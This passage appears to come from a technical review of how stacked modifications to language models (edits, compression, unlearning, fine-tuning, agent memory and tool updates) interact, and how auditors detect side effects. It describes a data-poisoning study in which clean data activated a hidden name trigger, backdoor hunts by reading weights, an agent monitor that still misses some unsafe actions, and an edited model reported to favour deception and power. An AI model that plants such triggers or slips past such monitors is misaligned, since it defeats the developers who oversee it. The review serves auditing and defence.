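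Rounding can cancel a small edit without affecting much else. Suppose quantized weights must be multiples of 0.1. If an edit moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5 and this part of the edit disappears, but if it moves the weight from 0.54 to 0.56, rounding turns a change of 0.02 into one of 0.1. The experiment did not measure how much of the loss came from rounding away small changes, but this effect would help explain why losses depend so strongly on the number of bits. Edits survived almost completely at 8 bits, while GPTQ at 3 bits left only 8% of the LoRA edits intact.

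The better order also depends on the compression method. Editing first worked better with GPTQ, while compressing first usually worked better with AWQ. However, the researchers generally had to decompress a compressed model before changing it, then compress it again. "Compressing first" therefore often meant compressing twice, which may have contributed to GPTQ's poor results in that order.

The 70% success rate for MEMIT followed by Wanda looks like an exception, and it does not show that light pruning generally destroys MEMIT edits. Edit success was higher, at 85%, when Wanda pruned 35% of the weights instead of 25%. It was 94% in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3, and the order of editing and pruning made almost no difference in Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B.

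Compressing a model before removing knowledge from it often made the removal less effective. RMU reduced the WMDP score to 29% in the uncompressed model, and the score was 27% after GPTQ compressed the resulting model to 4 bits. When GPTQ came first, RMU reduced the score only to 45%.

Compressing a model after removing knowledge from it did not always preserve the removal either. Gradient difference lowered the WMDP score to 26%, but pruning 25% of the weights with Wanda then raised it to 35%, and pruning 45% raised it to 46%. A model pruned to the same degree without any knowledge removal scored 50%, so the heavier pruning had undone most of the removal. With RMU, the score stayed at 29% under the same pruning.

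Gradient difference also made the model more sensitive to quantization. Quantizing the original model to 8 bits left its MMLU score at 62%, but quantizing it after gradient difference reduced the score from 52% to 35%. A developer who knew only how 8-bit quantization affected the original model would not have expected this drop.

### Three modifications in six orders

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also applied editing with MEMIT, unlearning with RMU and 25% pruning with Wanda to the same model in all six possible orders. They did this with both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B.

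| Order | Base: edit success | Base: WMDP | Instruct: edit success | Instruct: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune, remove, edit | 99.2% | 30.8% | 86.7% | 31.5% |
| Prune, edit, remove | 95.9% | 31.3% | 99.1% | 34.7% |
| Edit, prune, remove | 99.5% | 27.6% | 94.6% | 27.0% |
| Edit, remove, prune | 99.5% | 28.0% | 91.5% | 27.4% |
| Remove, prune, edit | 93.0% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 26.4% |
| Remove, edit, prune | 94.7% | 28.2% | 74.8% | 26.3% |

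No order of modifications caused a collapse. Across orders, MMLU scores varied by 2.5 points in the base model and 5.3 points in the instruction-tuned model, while edit success varied by 6.5 and 24.3 points, respectively.

The researchers advise developers to compress early, remove knowledge next and edit last. This contradicts their results for pairs, which favoured removal before compression, and the table does not support it well. In both models, the two orders that begin with pruning left more hazardous knowledge than the other orders. Editing last gave two of the three lowest success rates in the instruction-tuned model. The two orders that begin with editing did well on both criteria in both models.

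Pruning before RMU preserved MMLU better, by up to about five points. RMU may have had less effect on a pruned model, both on the hazardous knowledge and on everything else. Whatever the cause, differences of this size between two versions of the same model are a reason to test the actual sequence instead of relying on a general rule about order.

The study used at most 50 edits at a time and models of up to 9 billion weights. It shows that different kinds of modification can interfere with each other in small numbers, but it doesn't show how a few hundred edits and several removals would combine.

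### Whether edits survive fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it, as in the pharmacy example. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether edits survive training on unrelated data. They edited 50 CounterFact facts that the model knew with some confidence and, for comparison, left 100 other facts it knew unchanged.

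They then fine-tuned the edited GPT-2 XL on four kinds of data: web text, factual statements, film reviews to classify, and instructions with answers. They left out any example that shared a keyword with the tested facts, so the training data could not simply contradict an edit. For each kind of data, they trained every model until it reached the same level of performance.

They repeated the instruction training on Llama-3-8B. The table shows the share of facts still correct afterwards. MALMEN is an editor that uses a second network to compute the weight changes.

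| Editor | Edited facts | Facts from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

All the edits had succeeded before this fine-tuning. The share of pretrained facts that the model retained had already fallen from 100% to about 80% when the researchers edited it. MALMEN's two scores were nearly equal even though fine-tuning removed about a fifth of its edits and almost none of the remaining pretrained facts.

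ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL were far more fragile than the model's pretrained facts, even though the model gave them a higher probability. The new answers had an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the pretrained facts. For example, the model originally named Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, and ROME changed this to Apple with a probability of 99.2%. After less than half a pass through the web text, the probability of Apple had fallen to 29.7%. After two passes, the most likely answers were Intel, Nokia and Google.

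Wen and Zhang found that a model that lost an edit usually gave another answer of the same type rather than returning to its old answer. An auditor who only checks that the old answer is still absent would therefore miss most lost edits.

ROME's edits lasted best when the training data consisted of factual statements in the same form as the edits. With the other three kinds of data, ROME and MEMIT retained the fewest edits of all the methods. The format of later training data may therefore affect whether edits last, even when its content is unrelated to the edited facts.

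In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem with many more edits, in 254 configurations. They edited between 100 and 10,000 facts and then trained the models on common-sense questions or on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. For the training, they used full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA, a LoRA variant that treats the length and direction of weight changes separately. The table gives the success rates of 1,000 ZsRE edits before and after training on the common-sense questions.

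| Model and editor | Before | After LoRA or DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99% | 82–85% | 99% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 78% | 44–45% | 81% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93% | 55% | 25% |
| Llama-2-7B, AlphaEdit | 93% | 50–52% | 24% |

Edits usually became less reliable, by widely varying amounts. Full fine-tuning did not harm the edits in GPT-J but erased most of them in Llama 2. It even made some failed MEMIT edits succeed in GPT-2 XL. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits in the same batch can block one another, so losing one may allow another to take effect. Fine-tuning also tends to make a model answer with common words, which may happen to include the edit's target.

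Full fine-tuning seems to have damaged more than just the edits in Llama 2. After fine-tuning, success rates on CounterFact were 47% to 49% in five of six settings, across editors and numbers of edits. An unedited Llama 2 scored 20% because it usually rated the true object as more likely than the false one. A model that favored neither would score about 50%, so the fine-tuned model may have lost the original facts along with the edits.

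The paper's headline figure, that 25% of AlphaEdit's successful edits on GPT-J failed after fine-tuning, understates the losses. In the same experiment, with 10,000 edits, the success rate fell from 90% to 50%, so by the paper's own definition of success, at least 44% of the successful edits must have failed.

AlphaEdit generally lost more than MEMIT. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit's use of directions that existing knowledge hardly occupies, which they say later training can overwrite without increasing the training loss. This explanation is doubtful, because a plain gradient step changes a matrix's output only for inputs that overlap with the training inputs, so it should leave unused directions largely alone. Training may instead have changed earlier layers, which would change the keys.

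Fine-tuning on unrelated data is not a dependable way to remove a malicious edit, since most edits in GPT-J survived it. A developer who wants to keep edits can reapply them after fine-tuning, but only if the original edit requests are still on record.

### Which layers the fine-tuning changes

If an edit is stored in particular layers, a developer could try to protect it by freezing those layers during fine-tuning. The results of the two studies seem to conflict on whether this works.

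Wen and Zhang found that how well an edit survives later training depends on which layers are trained. They edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then trained only the layers after a chosen point. When that point was layer 40, the edited facts lasted as well as the pretrained ones. In another experiment, they edited layer 10 and trained five adjacent layers at a time. The edits degraded most when the five layers were centred on layer 10.

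Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on Llama 2. Edit success was 91% after they trained all layers, 58% after they trained only the edited layers, and 60% after they trained only the others. With 100 edits, the rates were 98%, 66% and 72%. They conclude that training fewer layers erases more edits because each trained layer has to change more.

However, both figures for training all layers match, to two decimal places, those in their main results for GPT-2 XL with DoRA. The main results for Llama 2 are much lower, at 52% to 57% with 1,000 edits and 61% to 66% with 100. If the Llama 2 figures are the correct comparison, training only the unedited layers preserved slightly more edits than training all layers, and the two studies agree.

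The difference in strength would also make sense. Wen and Zhang got their best result by training only layers well after the edit, which leaves both the edited matrix and the keys that reach it unchanged. Freezing only the edited layers does not protect the keys, because earlier layers can still change. However, a model with few trainable layers takes longer to learn a new task and may learn it less well.

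### Clean data that activates poisoned data

Data sets can interact much as modifications do. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data to a fine-tuning set can strengthen the effect of poisoned data in it. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 number lists that a copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written for a user named Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training set, the model answered 72% of test questions from "Michael" in German and still answered everyone else in English.

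The ordinary lists apparently taught the model that the name distinguished the poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in one training run, so the experiment does not show that clean data in a later update would have the same effect. The result still means that a developer cannot conclude a data set is safe because training on it alone did not change the model's behaviour.

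### Changes to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools

Some agents keep changing after deployment even though their weights stay fixed. They save lessons from past tasks in a memory, rewrite their own prompts, store procedures as reusable skills and create new tools. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether such updates can each be safe alone but unsafe together. The "harness" is all the software around the model.

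In one example, a rule allows an authorized group to use certain bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new account to those the group can use. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

The experiments used Qwen3-32B as the model and existing methods to generate the updates. Nobody designed the updates as attacks. For each task and each pair of updates to different components, the researchers ran the agent in four configurations:

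- 00, with neither update
- 10, with only the first
- 01, with only the second
- 11, with both

A pair of updates was eligible if the agent acted safely with neither update (00) and with each one alone (10 and 01), and if each update alone preserved the agent's performance on the task. An eligible pair counted as a failure if the agent violated a safety rule with both updates (11). The researchers also inspected the agent's tool calls and their consequences for evidence that the violation needed both updates.

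Each configuration excludes a different explanation. If 00 had failed, the original agent would have been unsafe, and if 10 or 01 had failed, one update would have been enough to cause the harm. The full comparison is needed to identify the combination as the likely cause. An agent can behave differently in two runs with the same configuration, so repeating each run would strengthen the inference.

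| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Eligible | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

Zhang and colleagues then tested three updates at a time, which takes eight configurations. They found 18 cases in which the agent was safe with no update, with each update alone and with every pair, but unsafe with all three, so testing only pairs would have missed them. Fifteen were among 138 eligible triples on AgentDojo, and three were among 578 on Agent Security Bench.

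### Checking combinations while the agent runs

The number of combinations grows too fast for a developer to test them all after every update. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep a graph of the combinations that might matter. Each node is one version of a component, such as a saved memory or a new tool. A link can join three or more nodes, unlike in an ordinary graph, so that the graph can represent the three-way failures. Some links record combinations that have already occurred, and others are predictions.

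When an update adds a node, the system looks at nearby parts of the graph and proposes links between the new node and existing ones. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, discards implausible proposals. While the agent works on a task, the system tracks which nodes are involved in the current decision. Once all of a link's nodes are involved, a safety checker examines the agent's next action before it takes effect.

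The table shows how many failures still got through, with the added time per task in brackets.

| Method | AgentDojo | Agent-SafetyBench | Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 22 of 157 | 2 of 11 | 19 of 1,243 |
| Retesting the whole harness after updates | 6 (77 s) | 1 (138 s) | 5 (98 s) |
| Checking every action | 1 (104 s) | 0 (140 s) | 0 (81 s) |
| Interaction graph | 2 (33 s) | 0 (28 s) | 1 (20 s) |

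The graph's residual failure rate was at most 1.3% on every benchmark. It performed nearly as well as checking every action, while sending only 20% to 34% of actions to the checker. Retesting the whole harness missed more failures because a test reveals an interaction only if the test task happens to activate it.

These results probably overstate how well the monitor would work in practice. The safety checker used each benchmark's own criterion for a violation, and a company would not have one for every harmful action its agent might take. The graph determines when the checker runs, but a weak checker would still approve bad actions. The agent also completed only 59% of the eligible AgentDojo tasks under this monitor, although each update alone had preserved its performance. The results do not include the completion rate without monitoring, so the cause of the shortfall is unclear.

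### Why the failure rates do not carry over

The failure rates depend heavily on which pairs the researchers tested. On AgentDojo, the 600 pairs came from 60 variants of one banking task, a refund calculation. Each pair combined the same tool with either the one memory or one of nine prompts, so all 22 failures involve that tool and the same kind of request. A different tool might have produced no failures, or many more.

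The eligibility rule also changes the failure rate. Only about a quarter of the AgentDojo pairs were eligible, so the 22 failures are 14% of the eligible pairs but less than 4% of all pairs tested. On Agent-SafetyBench, two failures among 11 pairs are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%, even if the pairs are independent.

Agent Security Bench covered ten kinds of agent, from finance to aerospace, and 47 tasks. For each agent, the researchers chose one new tool that could have serious consequences, such as a system shutdown controller. They excluded tasks whose wording might authorize the tool's use, and updates that led the agent to use the tool in an initial test. A developer who adds ordinary tools, or skips this screening, could see a very different rate. Zhang and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate how common such failures are in deployed systems.

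The rates also cannot serve as estimates for changes to a model's weights. Two weight changes alter the same numbers, so a later edit can weaken an earlier one on every input. A memory or a tool stays the same when a developer adds another component, and it can be deleted completely. Failures among agent components instead arise when one update provides the ability to do something harmful and another provides a reason to do it.

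The interaction graph has no direct equivalent for weights either. A monitor can record which memory an agent retrieved before calling a tool. But all the weight changes in a model are present in every calculation, and no log records which of them determined an answer.

The four-configuration test, by contrast, works for both. To apply it to weights, an auditor needs the original model, a copy with each change alone and a copy with both changes. If the developer applied the changes in sequence, the copy with both must have them applied in the same order as in the deployed model.

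## Comparing a model before and after modification

The four-configuration test works only if the auditor already knows which failure to look for. Someone who has edited ten facts about dates, relatives and places of death has no reason to check whether the model now describes actors as political exiles. To find such changes, the auditor must compare the original and modified models' answers on a wide range of subjects. Reading tens of thousands of answers takes people a long time, so recent methods use other language models for much of the work.

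### Proposing differences and testing them

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a pipeline with five main steps:

1. Sort a large collection of prompts into groups on similar subjects.
2. Have both versions of the model answer the same prompts with the same settings.
3. Show GPT-5 about 20 answers from each version for one group, and ask for a short hypothesis about how they differ.
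4. Show a cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the hypothesis and one new answer at a time, without revealing which version wrote it. This judge scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
5. Keep the hypotheses whose scores separate the two versions better than chance would explain.

The answers in step 4 come from prompts that GPT-5 has not seen, so a hypothesis that fits only the first 20 answers should fail. Finally, GPT-5 summarizes the surviving hypotheses as a few themes.

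Pope and colleagues measure separation by the AUC, the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher score than a random answer from the modified one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For each hypothesis they calculate a p-value, the probability of a separation at least as strong as the one observed if the hypothesis were useless.

Testing many hypotheses produces false discoveries. At the usual 5% threshold, about seven of 135 useless hypotheses would pass by chance. The pipeline therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 5% × (its rank ÷ the number of hypotheses). It accepts every hypothesis up to the last one that meets its threshold. With 135 hypotheses, a lone discovery needs a p-value of at most 0.00037, but the 40th smallest p-value can be as high as 0.015 and still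 meet its threshold. The procedure aims to keep the average share of false discoveries among the accepted hypotheses below 5%.

### Recovering planted personas

To check whether the pipeline finds known differences, Pope and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a copy instructed to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Hindu or a supporter of gun rights. They planted 36 personas, one at a time, and each time left out the prompts about that persona. With the Hindu persona, the copy answered a prompt about same-sex attraction by talking about the Vedas, and GPT-5 mentioned a "Hindu-dharma lens" in its hypothesis.

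The test ran four times for each persona. In every run, at least one of the 35 remaining groups of prompts produced a hypothesis that named the persona, and on average 65% of the groups did. A language model judged whether a hypothesis named the persona. On a sample of these judgments, it agreed with one human rater 83% of the time and with another 77% of the time. The two raters agreed with each other 77% of the time.

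The rate ranged from 88% for a desire to influence the world to 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights. The latter was probably low because Gemini was reluctant to play that role. Other personas, such as the gun rights supporter, appeared mainly on related subjects, so a narrow set of prompts could miss them.

These planted differences were much larger than most side effects. The average AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the edited model below. The experiment shows that the pipeline can describe a strong change in behaviour, but it gives little evidence about whether the pipeline can describe a weak one.

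### Three modified models

Pope and colleagues then compared three modified models with their originals: a Llama-3.1-8B trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, a Llama-3-8B with ten facts edited one after another using ROME, and a Llama-2-7B trained to forget Harry Potter.

The prompts came from three collections. Persona contains statements in 135 categories, and the model must say whether it would make each one. BOLD contains sentence openings from Wikipedia, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs, with their average AUC in brackets.

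| Modification | Persona | BOLD | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 of 135 (0.74) | 25 of 50 (0.70) | 13 of 15 (0.71) |
| Ten fact edits | 41 of 135 (0.63) | 37 of 50 (0.71) | 13 of 15 (0.71) |
| Harry Potter removal | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 (0.59) | fewer than 1 of 15 (0.58) |

These counts depend partly on the judge and on how many answers it scored per hypothesis, so they do not measure how much a model changed. The judge scored 120 answers per hypothesis for the reasoning model, 200 for the edited model and 400 for the Harry Potter model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or GPT-5 nano as the judge, the edited model's average count per collection fell from 29 to 14 or 17.

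The reasoning model stayed on the subject more often and rejected harmful statements more consistently. A yes/no score can miss large differences between models. On statements about narcissism, the probability of agreement changed by only 4 percentage points, but the judge could distinguish the two models' written answers with an AUC of 0.90 because the reasoning model analysed the statements step by step.

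The edited model is more relevant to an auditor of small changes. The edits raised accuracy on the edited questions from 36% to 98%, but the model often wrote about the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, whatever the prompt was about. When completing sentences about actors, it tended to describe them as exiles, prisoners or winners of human rights awards. It also turned ordinary questions into questionnaires with rating scales.

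Pope and colleagues attribute the drift to the content of the edits. One edit gave Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the place where a man had died, and another gave Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic. But no edit mentioned Belarus, so the explanation depends on a loose resemblance between the subjects.

They also report that the edited model more often justified harm and deception and favoured gaining power. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the change of topic. Three of the hypotheses supporting it had AUCs of 0.58 to 0.60 on their own group of prompts and 0.49 to 0.56 on the other groups. Each hypothesis also combines several claims. The one about deception also mentions religious and psychological language, which the judge may have used to recognize the edited model. The themes in the final summary were not themselves tested statistically. An auditor should treat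 the reported moral shift as a reason to run a targeted test in which raters score only whether an answer endorses harm.

The usual persona benchmark showed almost no sign of this. It compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token of the answer, and these probabilities changed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points across the 135 categories.

Removing the model's knowledge of Harry Potter left its answers to persona prompts practically unchanged, even though the judge scored more answers in this comparison than in any other. But on BOLD, the model got worse at completing sentences about real people and organisations, leaving blanks, giving vague descriptions and assigning people the wrong roles. None of the hypotheses describing these failures mentioned Harry Potter. The effect was mild (the highest AUC was 0.64), but a developer who tested only values and personality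 would have missed it.

The pipeline samples typical answers of at most 112 tokens. It is unlikely to find a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger phrase.

### The missing one-edit control

The ten-edit experiment cannot show whether the drift came from the accumulation of edits, because Pope and colleagues compared the original only with the model that had all ten. One edit may have been enough to cause it. Gupta and colleagues found that a single ROME edit could break a model.

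The obvious control is to make ten copies of the original model and apply a different edit to each. If the Tirana edit alone makes the model bring up Albania, that part of the drift can be explained without accumulation. If no single edit causes drift but all ten together do, the combination is responsible. Measuring how far each edit moved the weights would be a quick first check, since an exceptionally large change would be a likely cause.

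Pope and colleagues put the cost of the language models that propose and judge hypotheses at about $0.09 per hypothesis on average, and at $0.10 for the edited model. At the higher rate, a control that tests 200 hypotheses on each of ten single-edit models would cost about $200, plus the computing power to generate the answers.

They also quantized both models to 8 bits before comparing them. Quantization alone cannot explain the drift, because the original model was quantized too, but it may have changed the effect of the edits.

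### Which versions to compare

The auditor has to choose which two models the pipeline compares. For the pharmacy's assistant, which went through five changes from f0 to f5, three kinds of comparison are useful.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Models to build |
|---|---|---|
| f0 with f5 | How has the assistant changed over the year? | None, if f0 was saved |
| f0 with f1, f1 with f2, and so on | After which update did a change appear? | None, if every version was saved |
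| f5 with a version that lacks one change | Does the behaviour depend on that change? | Up to four |

Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss gradual drift. Suppose each update makes the assistant slightly more evasive, so that the judge separates neighbouring versions with an AUC of only 0.53. With 200 answers per hypothesis, a difference needs an AUC of about 0.64 to be detected as the only discovery among 135 hypotheses, so all five comparisons would probably find nothing. If the five shifts are equal and add up, and the judge's scores are normally distributed, the AUC between f0 and f5 is about 0.65. This is just above the threshold, so the audit may detect it.

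Comparing only f0 with f5 misses changes that cancel out. If the fact edits make answers longer and the refusal fix makes them shorter again, f0 and f5 give answers of similar length. But the long answers return if the pharmacy later withdraws the refusal fix.

An auditor who already has a specific symptom can find the update after which it appeared by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. With 20 updates, this takes at most five tests, provided the symptom stays once it has appeared. But that update may have caused the symptom only in combination with a previous one. In the earlier example, compression brought back a product's old name, possibly because the adapter had already weakened the edit.

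### Leaving one change out

To find out whether the adapter contributed, the auditor needs a version of the model with the other four changes but without the adapter. Subtracting the adapter's weights from f5 does not produce that version, because the pharmacy trained the refusal fix on a model that already contained the adapter and then rounded the result.

Subtracting an edit can mislead, as the two-number matrix from the theory section shows. Editing k1 and then k2 gave W = (1.24, 0.32), which returns the desired value of 1 for k2. Subtracting the first edit, (1, 0), leaves (0.24, 0.32), which returns only 0.4 for k2. If the developer had never made the first edit, the second alone would have returned 1, so the subtraction wrongly makes the second edit seem to fail without the first.

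The auditor therefore has to go back to the version before the omitted change and repeat the later steps:

- Without the refusal fix: compress f3.
- Without the adapter: train the refusal fix on f2, then compress.
- Without the handbook removal: merge the adapter into f1, train the refusal fix, then compress.
- Without the fact edits: repeat the removal on f0, then do everything after it.

The version without compression is f4, which already exists. The supplier trained the adapter on f0, so the auditor can reuse its weights but has to recompute every other step. This adds up to ten repeated steps for five changes and 190 for twenty. The auditor also needs the original data and settings for each step.

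Retraining introduces differences of its own, because the order of the examples and other random choices affect the result. The auditor can measure these differences by rerunning all five changes in sequence and comparing the resulting model with f5. A difference that also appears in this comparison is not evidence about the omitted change.

Leaving out one change at a time can still mislead an auditor about the cause. If the adapter and the compression are each enough to erase a product name, leaving out either one does not bring it back, so neither appears responsible. Applying each one alone to the edited model would show that each erases the name. If the name disappears only when both are applied, leaving out either one restores it, and an auditor who stopped after the first such result would miss the other change's role.

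### Comparing internal activations

Two models can give the same answers to the test prompts and still compute them differently. Comparing their activations, the numbers each network computes as it processes a text, may reveal a change that the answers do not. Researchers call this model diffing.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares a base model with its chat-tuned version using a crosscoder, a common tool for this purpose. A crosscoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct both models' activations from a shared dictionary of concepts, only a few of which are active at a time. Each concept has one vector for the base model's activations and one for the chat model's. If the base model's vector has zero length, the concept seems to be new in the chat model.

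That conclusion can be wrong because the training favours sparse explanations and can shrink the base model's direction to zero even when the base model uses the concept. An auditor would then report a concept the base model already had as a side effect of the update.

For small updates, it may be better to analyse activation differences directly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that these differences can reveal training on a narrow subject. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) argues for using them to find hidden triggers, since the change itself is what matters in that task. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) instead adapts the crosscoder to narrow fine-tuning.

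All these methods require running both versions on the same texts and recording their activations, which an outside auditor who can only send prompts cannot do. They can also require a lot of data. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison of two models. A language model then described the concepts, and the researchers checked relevant ones by adding them to a model's activations and observing how its behaviour changed.

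A crosscoder trained on f0 and f5 would give the pharmacy one list of differences for the whole year. To match each difference to an update, the auditor would again need the versions in between.

### Reading changes from the weights

An auditor who has both sets of weights can subtract one from the other. Immediately after a ROME edit, the difference is a rank-one change in a single matrix, which is easy to recognize. If the edited model is then fully fine-tuned or quantized, nearly every weight differs and the edit no longer stands out.

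Several recent projects use language models to interpret the differences between a model before and after modification. *WaXup* (2026) trains a model to describe in words what another model has learned from a weight change. Its training data includes merged models, so some of its examples are averages of several changes, which are simpler than changes computed one after another.

Other experiments test whether a language model can find a hidden backdoor. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's Astra received the weights of small language models and had to identify the poisoned one without running them. It chose correctly in all 10 runs when the poisoning had happened during training, but in only 7 when it had happened in later fine-tuning. It never found the trigger phrase. The task was easier than a real audit because Astra knew that one of the models was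 poisoned.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes tests of auditors with more access. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could read a model's weights and run it. Of 114 models with a backdoor in a few neurons, GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Another agent could read the fine-tuning data and question the model from before and after fine-tuning. It flagged the model in 56% of its audits of harmful fine-tunes, at a threshold that wrongly flagged harmless ones 1% of the time, but the test covered only eight harmful and five harmless models.

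A small, useful weight change can still be unsafe. *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (2026) describes a repair that improved a model's mathematics but also added a behaviour nobody had requested.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for identifying an edit from the edited matrix alone. The method feeds the model a fixed, meaningless input, inserts edited matrices one after another, and trains other weights in the model until the model outputs the object that each edit introduced. After training on 600 matrices, it correctly identified the object of new ROME edits in 96% of cases on Llama-3-8B and 91% on Qwen2.5-7B. With AlphaEdit, it was correct in less than 3% of cases.

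Every matrix in this test contained only one edit. Making the training examples also normally requires the original matrix, and an auditor who has the original can find the edit by subtracting it from the edited matrix.

### Undoing edits without the original

Youssef and colleagues also reverse edits without knowing what they were. They write the edited matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, as the singular-vector merging methods do, and delete the strongest pieces. This works because a ROME edit is usually so large that it dominates them. Deleting up to 15 pieces restored the original model's next token in 94% of cases on GPT-2 XL, 80% on Llama-3-8B and 63% on Qwen2.5-7B.

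The method also partly worked on models with 1,000 edits, made in batches of 100. It restored 81% of the original predictions on GPT-2 XL and 49% on Qwen2.5-7B after editing with MEMIT, and 62% on Llama-3-8B after AlphaEdit. These figures use the best number of deleted pieces, which the researchers found by comparing results with the original model's answers. An auditor without the original would have to guess that number.

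Deleting the strongest pieces removes good edits along with bad ones. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to undo only chosen edits. The method weakens individual numbers within the strongest pieces until the model's predictions for the chosen facts match those of a copy of the model with those pieces deleted. It needs the edited weights and a list of the facts to restore, but not the original model or a record of the other edits.

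In one experiment, Llama-3-8B received 100 CounterFact edits, 50 of which were then undone. For comparison, the same 50 facts were also edited back with AlphaEdit. The table shows how often the next token matched the original model's for the undone facts, and the edited model's for the other 50.

| Original editor | Undone facts, new method | Undone facts, edited back | Other edits, new method | Other edits, edited back |
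|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 76% | 76% | 84% | 91% |
| MEMIT | 59% | 59% | 55% | 77% |
| AlphaEdit | 50% | 51% | 57% | 79% |

Before the reversal, 21% to 28% of the chosen facts already matched the original. Editing the facts back worked about as well as the new method on the chosen facts and did less damage to the other edits. On ZsRE after ROME, the new method restored more of the facts (73%, compared with 61% for editing them back) and did about the same damage to the other edits.

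Undoing edits one at a time could in principle show which of many edits causes an unwanted behaviour, but damage to the other edits is a serious problem for this use. On Llama-3-8B with 100 CounterFact edits made by another editor, SimIE, undoing one edit with the new method changed the predictions for about seven of the other 99. If the behaviour disappeared, any of those seven changes could be the reason. Using a second edit to restore the original fact changed the predictions for only about one other edit, but Caddeo and colleagues found that this also moves the rest of the model further from its original state.

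## Statistical certificates for a sequence of updates

The methods in the previous section compare two finished models to find any differences. A developer can also state before training where an update should change the model's decisions, and test afterwards how many other decisions it changed. Usama and Qadir turned this test into a statistical guarantee and measured whether real updates can meet it. Most ordinary updates failed by a wide margin, but adding a term to the training loss let most of them pass.

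### Declaring the scope before training

The guarantee covers decisions, which are outputs that a program can compare, such as the option a model chooses in a multiple-choice question. Before training, the developer writes down a declared scope, the set of inputs on which the update is supposed to change decisions. The scope can be a rule ("questions about news topics"), a description that a fixed language model applies to each input, or a score with a threshold.

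The developer then publishes a hash of this specification, a short code computed from its text. Anyone can later recompute the hash to check that the scope has not been altered. Without this check, the developer could define the scope after training to include everything that had changed.

Three quantities describe the result:

- the scope mass, m, is the share of traffic (the inputs users send) that lies inside the declared scope;
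- the in-scope change, c, is the share of inputs inside the scope on which the candidate decides differently from the incumbent;
- leakage is the share of inputs outside the scope on which the candidate decides differently from the incumbent.

Together they give the share of all decisions that changed:

total change = m × c + (1 − m) × leakage

A developer has to report the scope mass along with the leakage, because a scope that covers all traffic leaves nothing outside to leak.

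One of the updates adapted Qwen2.5-7B to medical questions, which made up 18.4% of the traffic. It changed 22.1% of the decisions inside that scope and 9.9% of those outside it. As shares of all decisions, these are 4.1% and 8.1%, so the update changed about 12% in total, and only a third of the changes were where the developer wanted them.

A limit on total change cannot separate the wanted third of the changes from the rest. Even with no leakage, this update would have changed 4.1% of all decisions and failed a 2% limit. A 5% limit would pass a version with no leakage, but it would also pass an update that changed no medical answers and 6% of all the others.

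Accuracy scores also hide such changes, as in the pharmacy's benchmark. The medical update raised out-of-scope accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of out-of-scope answers switched between right and wrong, and another 2.2% changed from one wrong answer to another.

### A test that needs no labels

Operators don't need to know the right answers to count the out-of-scope inputs on which the two models decide differently. But a standard confidence limit is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, and operators look at the running count and stop once they like it. Usama and Qadir simulated updates with leakage of exactly 2%, recomputed a standard limit after every five inputs, and stopped as soon as the limit fell below 2%. This procedure wrongly certified 33% of the updates, although the nominal error rate was 5%.

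Their own test stays valid however often the operator looks. Suppose S of the first t out-of-scope decisions have changed. For every possible leakage rate p, the test computes the ratio

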